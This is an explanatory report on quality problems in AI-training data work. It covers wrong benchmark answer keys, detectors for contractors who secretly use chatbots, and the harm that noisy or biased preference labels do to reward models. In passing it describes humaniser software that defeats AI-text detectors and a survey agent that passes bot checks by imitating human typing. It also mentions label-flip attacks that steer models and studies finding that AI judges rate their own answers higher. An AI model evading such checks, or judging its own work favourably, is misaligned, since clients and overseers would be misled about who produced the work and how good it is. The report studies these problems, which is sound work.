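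Either figure is high for an exam written by people who put their names to it. But the rule that a question had to stump the models would produce many errors even if every writer were honest, because a model can fail a question when it is hard or when its official answer is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers. The models get 760 of the 950 sound questions right, so the organisers discard those and keep 190. The models' answers differ from nearly all of the 50 wrong answers, so those questions stay too. The exam then has about 240 questions, and roughly a fifth of them have wrong answers, compared with a twentieth of the submissions.

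Reviewers could have removed most of the 50, but five minutes each was not enough time. A question that takes a specialist a day to write may take another specialist hours to check.

The prizes may have lowered quality by rewarding obscure or tricky questions and by tempting some people to submit answers they weren't sure of. But they probably also attracted better writers, and nobody ran the same contest without prizes for comparison. An auditor who finds a wrong answer can't tell whether its author doubted it but wanted the prize or believed it was correct.

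Commercial projects often have the same weakness. Dana, too, has to find a question that the client's model gets wrong. If she misremembers the law on deposits, she will mistake the model's correct answer for a failure and write a rubric that penalises it. Her reviewer would have to look up the law to notice the error.

A team at Alibaba has since checked all 2,500 questions on the exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). The team sent each question to outside specialists and had several AI models attempt it eight times, and then its own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as published. Two independent groups of experts proposed corrections for most of the others that seemed fixable, and the team ended up with 1,143 repaired questions. It left the remaining 689 as uncertain.

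This doesn't mean that almost three-quarters of the exam was wrong, because some repairs affected only the written explanation or the notation, and the uncertain questions may be sound. The doubtful cases were concentrated in engineering, physics, the humanities and social sciences, where the reviewers often couldn't establish the right answer. Using models in the check may also have biased it, since a wrong official answer that the models shared would have attracted less suspicion than one they all rejected. Alibaba also makes AI models and tested two of its own on the corrected exam.

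The errors the team found look mostly like mistakes by people who knew their subject but whose work nobody had checked properly. Among the questions that failed the first check, the problem was usually sound, but only about half of the official answers were fully valid, and more of the explanations were invalid than valid. In the computer science questions the team repaired, 95% of the faults in the problem text were notation or formatting errors that changed its meaning. A second reader with enough time could have caught many of these.

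One of the computer science questions concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics processors perform the two models' calculations in slightly different ways and so get different results. Zhai and colleagues corrected this to exactly 100%, because the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware. The question's writer evidently knew a good deal about graphics processors, so a recording of their screen might well have shown an expert working honestly towards the wrong answer.

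## How reliably cheating can be detected

Two numbers measure how well a tool distinguishes cheating from honest work: the share of cheating it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of honest work it wrongly flags. To work out how likely it is that a flagged contractor cheated, a manager also needs to know how common cheating is.

Suppose contractors submit 1,000 answers, and chatbots wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of chatbot answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag 90 chatbot answers and 45 honest ones, so a third of the flagged answers would be honest. If chatbots wrote only 20 of the 1,000, the same detector would flag 18 chatbot answers and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers would be honest.

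Contractors also submit many answers, which gives a detector many chances to be wrong. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, an honest contractor who submits 50 answers has about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^50). Waiting for three flags before acting would cut the chance of acting against that contractor to 1.4%. But if the detector reacts to a contractor's usual style, the errors aren't independent, and a few honest people will get most of the false flags and look guiltier as they submit more answers.

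*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a similar effect for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Both rarely labelled a human essay as AI, but their error rates were higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" verdicts and its less confident ones.

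### Text detectors on longer passages

Early AI-text detectors often flagged honest work by non-native English writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but on average flagged 61% of the exam essays as AI-written. Of the 91 exam essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, according to Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

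The exam essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially predictable wording. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer essays, so editing an essay this way could have spared a student an accusation of using ChatGPT.

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far less human writing than RoBERTa, an older open-source detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write matching ones. With the cut-off at the middle of each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

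The research group Epoch AI tested newer versions (June 2026) of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a later version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period expected to contain no AI text, and it flagged two. At that rate, Pangram would flag about one in 200 honest contractors at least once over 50 answers.

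A platform may not get such results. Epoch AI chose well-known writers for its test, and neither Epoch AI nor Jabarian and Imas reported separate results for people writing in a second language. Pangram caught only 71% of the non-English AI text in the web study, which matters to platforms that hire people to write in Malay or Spanish. None of these tests covered ZeroGPT, a detector that Scale AI recommended to its supervisors.

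Contractors who cheat could also make AI text harder to detect by giving the model a few old reports to imitate. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a basic prompt. When the researchers gave the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the pieces, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

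### Edited text

Detectors can't distinguish an answer a chatbot wrote from one it only polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 academic abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions and GPTZero 38%. The prompt asked for a rewrite rather than a grammar check, so lighter corrections might have triggered fewer flags. On a project that allows such help, punishing people over these flags would penalize those who did the thinking themselves.

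A cheat can use a "humaniser", software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. After the researchers ran the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, both detectors missed at least 96% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humaniser, StealthGPT, so a detector that resists one humaniser may fail against another.

| Text | Measure | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
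|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, before 2020 (Jabarian and Imas) | Wrongly flagged | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Human, about 500 words (Epoch AI) | Wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI, basic prompt (Epoch AI) | Missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI, imitating an author (Epoch AI) | Missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| 2013–15 abstracts, polished by AI (Karr and colleagues) | Flagged | 64% | 38% | Not tested |
| 2013–15 abstracts, AI versions after a humaniser (Karr and colleagues) | Missed | 98.5% | 96% | Not tested |

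### Short answers

Dana's revised ninth criterion, "names at least one source of free legal help", is nine words long. Many detectors score a passage by averaging the evidence from each token (a word or part of a word), and an average over a few tokens is noisy. Honest scores then spread out, and more of them cross the threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for this. If a threshold gives a 1% false positive rate at length n₀, and the average score of human text doesn't change with length, the rate at length n is

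1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At half the original length the rate is 5%, and at a quarter it is 12%.

Real detectors vary more than the formula suggests. Janga and Zhan set thresholds that gave a 5% false positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). With the same thresholds, the open-source detector Binoculars flagged 29% of human passages that were ten tokens long. A simpler detector flagged only 1%, because its average score for human text fell as passages got shorter, but it also caught very little AI text.

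Setting a separate threshold for each text length controls false positives, but detectors still miss cheating. With the false positive rate held near 5%, Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 11% at ten. If chatbots wrote 100 of 1,000 ten-token answers, about four in five of the answers it flagged would be honest work. Janga and Zhan recommend against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

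Other tests also found that detectors can wrongly flag many short human texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a detector called RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a detector for Kazakh wrongly flagged 27% of 50-word human texts at its default setting. Retraining it partly on short excerpts halved that rate, and setting thresholds by text length lowered it to 1.3%, though the detector then missed a third of the short AI texts.

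Pangram again did best among the commercial tools. Jabarian and Imas measured its false positive rate on passages under 50 words as at most 2.5% in any genre. That would be acceptable for screening answers in bulk, but a platform that checked each criterion separately would soon wrongly flag a contractor who writes a dozen a day.

### Pasting, typing and speed

Records of how a contractor produced an answer don't depend on style, so they avoid some of these problems. But a single paste is weak evidence of cheating, because 31% of participants in Xu and Malkin's surveys copied or pasted something at least once. The researchers therefore looked for patterns, such as at least one paste for every open question. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, then deleted those words before submitting.

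Other signals were less useful. Suspected chatbot users switched browser tabs more often, but a rule based on tab switches missed many of them and flagged many people who weren't suspected. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. A platform that looks only for suspiciously quick work would have missed most of them. The researchers had no independent way to know who had used a chatbot, so they could only compare these signals with one another and with what participants admitted.

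Xu and Malkin doubted that many people would retype a chatbot's answer, because doing so saves no time on a short survey. But retyping would save a lot of time on expert work like Dana's, which took her three hours. A contractor who retypes an answer from a phone leaves no paste event, and the only sign might be an odd typing rhythm, with few pauses or revisions.

### Westwood's survey agent

An AI agent can imitate human typing as well as human answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built to take online surveys. Its software reads each page and passes the question to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model has an invented identity, including an age, income and level of education, and a record of its earlier answers. The software then enters the model's reply with realistic reading times and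 mouse movements. It types one key at a time, making and correcting mistakes. A single prompt of about 500 words covers the whole survey.

Westwood tested the agent on 20 attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer that are meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It answered each one 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also avoided traps that ask for things most people can't do but AI models can, such as writing a program in the old language FORTRAN. It declined these requests 97.7% of the time. The study won a prize from the journal PNAS (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026).

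Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and past behaviour. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. PNAS rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific. Their main point is still reasonable for surveys but weaker for AI-training platforms, because a contractor who runs an agent on their own verified account can take the identity-check selfie themselves and leave the agent to do the work.

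Later tests were more encouraging. According to Retraction Watch, Prolific's own detector caught all 125 surveys that AI completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that a test of typing and pasting flagged none of 211 people who took a survey in person and caught every commercial agent working alone. The test still caught the agents when they had an expanded version of Westwood's prompt, though they apparently didn't have his typing software. When a person helped one of the agents, ChatGPT Atlas, the test caught only 63% of the surveys.

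The researchers also gave an expert full knowledge of the tests and let them practise. The expert's agent passed every test the expert tried to beat. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The researchers found that cost somewhat reassuring, but a Mercor contractor on $90 an hour earns that much in about four minutes.

### Gold tasks

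Gold tasks have the same weakness as attention checks, because they test whether an answer is right, not who produced it. In the earlier example with a pass mark of eight out of ten, a careful contractor failed about 7% of the time. Someone who copied from a chatbot that gets 95% right would fail about 1% of the time. The platform would remove a larger share of honest contractors than of cheats.

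Simple reading questions can still catch carelessness, which sometimes goes with cheating. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67% of suspected chatbot users passed one, compared with 91% of the others. The chatbots the researchers tried all answered it correctly, so the suspected users may have asked a chatbot only for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. The question would not have caught anyone who used a chatbot for everything.

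A gold task can also have a wrong answer, as many questions in Humanity's Last Exam did. It then penalises the contractors who know the subject best.

### Ratings and agreement with peers

When a contractor compares two model answers, the whole submission may be a single letter. That leaves no text for a detector to analyse, and the contractor can submit an AI's choice without pasting anything. Timing may not help either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which showing people a model's suggested labels didn't make them faster, but did move their labels towards the model's.

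The remaining evidence is the pattern of a contractor's choices over many items. The simplest method is to flag people who often disagree with their colleagues, but honest people disagree too, as OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors did. Cheats who use the same chatbot will agree with one another far more often, so if there are enough of them, the honest contractors will look unreliable.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to solve this by measuring how much workers agree beyond what copying a chatbot would produce. The platform first asks a chatbot to do the same comparisons. It then takes, for example, all those on which the chatbot preferred answer A. If Dana and a colleague both read the answers, they will tend to prefer B on the same items, so their choices will match more often on the same item than on different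 items paired at random. Dana's score is the difference between these two rates of agreement. If she copies the chatbot, she picks A nearly every time, so the two rates are about the same and her score is roughly zero.

The researchers tested the method on real preference ratings after replacing some workers with simulated cheats, including ones who copied GPT-4. They measured how often a randomly chosen honest worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where guessing would give 50%. Their method averaged 85%, against 65% to 70% for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of trials, the alternatives fell to 45% or less, so they ranked cheats above honest workers more often than the reverse.

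Even 85% is too low to justify banning anyone on the score alone, though some of the low-scoring "honest" workers may have cheated. The method also requires the platform to guess roughly which chatbot the cheats use, and several people to rate the same items. In the preference data, each worker had rated about 180 items. The method doesn't work for Dana's rubric, because nobody else has written it.

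### Second opinions

A second check can make a flag much more reliable if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the example of 1,000 answers, if the platform ran such a check, with the same accuracy, on the 135 flagged answers, 81 chatbot answers and about two honest ones would still be flagged.

A second text detector is a poor check on the first, because detectors often react to the same features of the text. In Liang's study, 18 of the 91 exam essays were wrongly flagged by all seven detectors. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, that would have happened to at most about three essays. Detectors can also contradict each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles and found that they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, only Pangram had labelled the article as AI.

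Researchers seem to rely more on their own reading than on automated detectors. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, only five of the 44 who had noticed chatbot answers used detectors. Experience with ChatGPT appears to help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who often use it to write accurately recognise AI text.

Xu and Malkin's two raters mostly agreed about which answers looked AI-written. But they accepted 11 participants whom the copying rules and self-reports had flagged, and suspected six others who had not been flagged. The flagged answers also tended to be more polished and detailed than the rest. A reviewer who treats polish as a warning sign will suspect good professional writers, the people an expert platform is trying to hire.

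### Disputed deactivations

Some contractors lose their accounts by mistake. The best evidence is the list of mistaken bans in Scale AI's leaked files. Contractors' stories suggest that the problem is wider but can't show how common it is. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned $20 to $30 on Outlier over roughly three days. While waiting for the money, the worker received an email about an unspecified policy breach, lost the account and was never paid. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's questions about unpaid wages but didn't answer the specific ones.

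A petition to Scale's leadership, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that hundreds of people who followed the rules lost their accounts and earnings without warning, explanation or any way to appeal. Other companies face similar complaints. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) reports opaque dismissals at Uber's AI-training business. Some of the people who complain may have cheated, and a platform that explained every ban in detail would help cheaters avoid the next ban.

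The petition may be wrong that contractors can't appeal. *Reddit Escalations*, a form that appears to come from Outlier, tells people who think they were unfairly deactivated to email support, wait four days and then submit their ticket number. No public figures show how many appeals succeed. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because wrongly banned contractors may give up and cheats have nothing to lose by appealing.

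Karr and colleagues recommend judging a suspected text alongside its drafts, its revision history and the author's explanation of the work. Outlier's confidentiality rules make it hard for contractors to supply drafts. But if Outlier's page records every edit, as the audit of its trackers suggests, the company may already have the evidence that would clear an honest contractor. In Dana's case, a replay of the session would show three hours of false starts and rewritten criteria.

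## What bad feedback does to models and evaluations

Since no check catches everything, some bad feedback reaches the client. The harm depends partly on how much there is and partly on whether the errors are in the same direction. A tired contractor who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes random errors, while one who always prefers the longer answer has a systematic bias. Errors are correlated when several contractors make them on the same items, perhaps because they misread the same vague instruction or asked the same chatbot.

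### Random errors and bias

The formula that OpenAI's reward model used to turn the gap between two scores into a probability is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Turned around, it gives the score gap implied when a share P of people prefer A:

score of A − score of B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 90% of people prefer A, the gap is 2.20. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give a second formula for what happens when errors flip some of the labels. Here p is the true preference and ε is the chance that a label gets flipped:

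observed preference = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With 20% of labels flipped at random, a true preference of 0.90 for A over B becomes 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. The implied reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, less than half its true size, but the reward model still scores A above B. Random flips can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the labels.

Flipped labels also limit how bad an answer can look. If a fifth of labels are flipped, only 80% will favor answer A even when everybody prefers it, which implies a score gap of 1.39. An answer that nobody prefers to A scores only slightly worse than one that a tenth of people prefer. The client can still find the right order by buying more data. When a comparison is close, it needs about 2.8 times as many labels to be as sure of the winner as it would be with no flipped labels.

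Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias in them. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers. If 20% of their labels are flipped at random, 56% still favour the shorter answer. If 20% of the labels instead come from a chatbot that always picks the longer answer, only 48% favour the shorter one. The reward model then learns to rank the longer answer higher, and more labels from the same mix of people and chatbot reinforce that error.

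### Three raters, two of them copying

Suppose a platform takes the majority answer of three raters, who each pick the correct one of two options 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If two of them instead copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, they always vote together and the third rater can't change the result. The majority is then right only 80% of the time.

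| | Three independent raters | Two copy the same chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 80% |
| Average agreement between pairs | 68% | 79% |
| All three agree | 52% | 68% |
| Wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| The honest third rater is outvoted | 16% | 32% |

Agreement goes up because the two copiers always agree with each other, while each agrees with the third rater 68% of the time. Platform operators who tracked only agreement would mistake the increase for better work.

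Contractors who use different chatbots can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. The overlap was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for almost every question at least one of the 15 chose the right answer.

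Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. They studied AI judges, models that choose the better of two answers as a contractor would. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, the three raters in the table are equivalent to 1.8 independent raters when two of them copy, though a simple majority vote among them is only as accurate as one rater.

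These errors can change which model appears better. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between two systems when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but not when they allowed for the overlap. An evaluation team could make the same error with human ratings if it didn't know that some came from a chatbot. Banning chatbots wouldn't make the raters' votes fully independent, because people share mistakes even without chatbots.

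### Experiments with swapped preferences

Researchers can measure the effect of bad preference labels by swapping labels on purpose and training on the result. Wu (2026) did this in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapping up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels cut the reward model's accuracy (how often it picked the answer people preferred) by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between its scores for the two answers shrank steadily as more labels were swapped, as the Bradley-Terry formula would suggest. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap in a small model, while a larger model took 33%. A client that checks only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking gap.

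The harm from labeling errors depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. When Wu swapped the answers in the 30% of pairs where they were closest, the scores lost nearly all their value. Swapping the 30% with the clearest winners did much less harm, probably because a reward model learns most from close calls. This is a problem for clients because hurried contractors are also most likely to guess or ask a chatbot when the call is close.

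Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half of the training labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, yet the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. Its scores also depended more on length. A reward model trained on noise scores answers by something simple, such as their length, rather than at random.

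The data these experiments started with was already noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF are noisy. Much of that may be honest disagreement, since careful people differ on roughly one comparison in four.

Other results suggest that moderate random noise does fairly little harm to reward models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random label noise scored 80.4% on a standard test, compared with 84.3% without added noise. It did better on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult conversations, where the right choice is less obvious.

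Noise that depends on the content of the answers can do more damage. Xu and colleagues flipped labels more often for some pairs of answers than others, based on features such as answer length. They then trained a small language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. On one dataset, the model's accuracy fell from 68% with clean labels to 62% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 52%, barely better than guessing, with 40% flipped. On another dataset, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting version's 87% of the time when the labels were clean. With 10% flipped, that fell to 34%, so training had made the model worse.

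The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. The larger models tolerated errors better in both Wu's and Xu's work, so a frontier model might tolerate them better still, but neither experiment tested one. People can also flip labels deliberately to steer a model, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists several experiments in which such attacks worked.

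### Wrong answer keys

Developers can use contractors' reference answers as answer keys. In maths or programming, a computer compares the model's answer with the key and rewards a match. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a model trained entirely on wrong answers did 8% to 10% worse on maths tests than one trained on correct answers. Some earlier studies had suggested that models could learn almost as well from a wrong key as from a right one. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in one such study, found that at least 16% were correct, and removed those before making their comparison.

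Their second experiment is closer to contractors' work because it used mistakes that people had made. The researchers found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset used to train models to turn questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The errors could have occurred without cheating, because a question in ordinary English can be ambiguous and the right query depends on what is in the database.

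Smaller numbers of wrong answers do less harm. In Zhu and Kang's maths experiment, an answer key with 10% wrong answers lowered performance by about 1.5%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that results mostly stayed close to normal with up to 30% wrong answers, though this varied between models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a theory that fits both findings, in which errors in the checking mostly slow learning until they pass a threshold. Above that threshold, further training makes the model worse.

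A test can tolerate fewer mistakes than a training set. If 5% of an exam's official answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95%. A slightly weaker model could score higher by making some of the same mistakes as the question writers. This matters most when the leading models are only a few points apart.

### Models that favour their own answers

A contractor who asks a chatbot to compare two answers introduces the chatbot's preferences into the feedback, and these may include a preference for its own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models for this bias. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the rank a model gave its own answer and the average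 rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias was two places.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at almost three places, and the smaller of two Qwen models had the smallest, at a third of a place. Showing the models who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. The models may favour answers that resemble what they would have written. The doctors' review was incomplete, so the study can't show whether a model or its seven rivals ranked an answer more accurately.

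*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using criteria that a computer can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether code passes a test. Some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a medical test with human-written rubrics, this bias shifted models' scores by up to ten points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points compared with a panel of judges. A precise rubric like Dana's therefore helps only if the grader is impartial.

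Some researchers think such results exaggerate the bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggested that a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and might choose its own by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often chose the replacement too, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance, though some bias remained.

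Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality and found that models can be biased against their own answers as well as towards them. A client therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores a chatbot gives its own answers. It would have to test each chatbot used as a judge, and a contractor who secretly uses one won't tell the client which it is.

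Chatbot-written training data can also affect later evaluations. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on text from the judge or a related model. If contractors secretly write many of a client's demonstrations with ChatGPT, and the client later uses an OpenAI model as a judge, a model trained on them may score well partly because it writes like ChatGPT. The client would have no reason to suspect this, because it thinks it paid for human writing.

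### People who check a chatbot's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested whether it is safe to let a chatbot draft judgements for a person to review. They recruited 410 annotators from Prolific, who produced over 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose which of 20 labels applied to each quote, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted as correct if at least three chose it.

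A control group of annotators worked without help. Other groups saw labels from GPT-4, shown as plain suggestions, as suggestions marked as coming from AI, or as highlights already on the page. Another group saw suggestions from Llama, Meta's open model. The annotators could reject any suggested label.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
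| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured score (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's measured score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–91 seconds |

GPT-4's F1 score rose by 0.32 when researchers replaced an answer key that people had written alone with one that people wrote after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1, rewarding a model for finding the right labels and penalising it for adding wrong ones. GPT-4's labels were the same both times. The same thing happened with Llama. An AI developer could inflate a model's score this way without noticing if its contractors checked their judgements against the model they were supposed to be testing.

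The suggestions also changed how often New Yorkers appeared to base their vaccination decisions on data. Without help, annotators found four quotes in which people did this, but with GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, they found 19. A health official could draw quite different conclusions about what persuades people depending on which set of labels they read.

The annotators seem to have kept paying attention. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, and those who had suggestions felt more confident. The suggestions didn't save time, perhaps partly because annotators who saw them were also asked whether the suggestions were useful. People adopted the suggestions even when told they came from AI.

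Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than the annotators' first ideas. The task was subjective, and the control group's majority vote isn't a definitive answer either. The annotators weren't experts, and a lawyer such as Dana might be more willing to reject a bad suggestion about housing law. But even if the suggestions improved the labels, those labels were no longer an independent test of GPT-4.

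People can also defend judgements they never made. Wu asked 50 participants on Prolific to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices, but on some pages showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some wrote detailed reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. Asking contractors to justify their ratings, even on a live call, may therefore reveal little about whether the ratings were their own. Asking someone to explain a long piece of legal work is probably a better test.

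### Training on model output

Chatbot-written demonstrations also raise the worry of model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes this as a progressive loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on their own output. Rare content disappears first. If one answer in a hundred mentions an unusual but useful legal remedy, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained on a sample without the remedy may never suggest it, in which case a later model trained only on the first one's answers won't either.

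Secret chatbot use by contractors is unlikely to cause full model collapse by itself. The strongest results concern models trained repeatedly on synthetic data alone, whereas a client usually mixes contractors' work with much other text. Developers also deliberately train on model output after removing the worst of it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analysed this mathematically in a simple statistical model and found that filtering synthetic data with a verifier can improve the next model in the short term, depending partly on how biased and selective the verifier is.

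Contractors who review other people's work are one such verifier. If a chatbot writes a demonstration and an expert reviewer corrects its mistakes, the client gets a useful demonstration, though not what it ordered. If the reviewer also uses a chatbot, the client's model keeps the gaps that the experts were supposed to fill, which is a more likely harm than collapse.

### Filtering and noise-tolerant training

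Clients can try to remove bad labels before training, most simply by keeping only the items on which contractors agree. This removes many random errors but keeps the errors that contractors share, and it discards close comparisons on which honest people disagree.

A better filter gives less weight to agreement between raters who tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested this on AI judges, using a small set of trusted answers to find which judges made mistakes together. The filter worked best when many judges were wrong on the same items, but a different one worked better when only a small group shared a weakness. They then trained a program to choose between the methods and tested it on eight other datasets, where it chose a plain majority vote every time. Elaborate voting rules may add little in practice, but a few hundred answers that the client has verified itself would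 help with any method.

Another approach is to keep the bad labels and train in a way that tolerates them. Xu and colleagues' method estimates the chance that each label was flipped, gives doubtful labels less weight, and can reverse a label that is probably wrong. With 40% of labels flipped, it reached 71% accuracy on the dataset where ordinary training fell to 52%. However, the researchers created the flips with the same general kind of formula that the method uses to detect them, and contractors' real mistakes may not follow that pattern.

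Zhu and Kang tried five methods meant to help with wrong answer keys. With half of the answers wrong, even the best method did no better than the basic algorithm and scored at least 3% below a model trained on clean data. Some of these methods assume that errors are equally likely on every question, but people make more mistakes on hard ones. If every contractor copies the same wrong answer, the labels look exactly as they would if that answer were right. No training method can detect that mistake by itself, so the client needs some other source of truth.

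### Automatic checks and AI feedback

A computer can be that other source when it can check the answer directly, as with code. But somebody still has to write the tests, which can miss unusual cases, especially on difficult programming tasks. With legal advice, a computer could check that a cited law exists, but not whether the advice suits the tenant.

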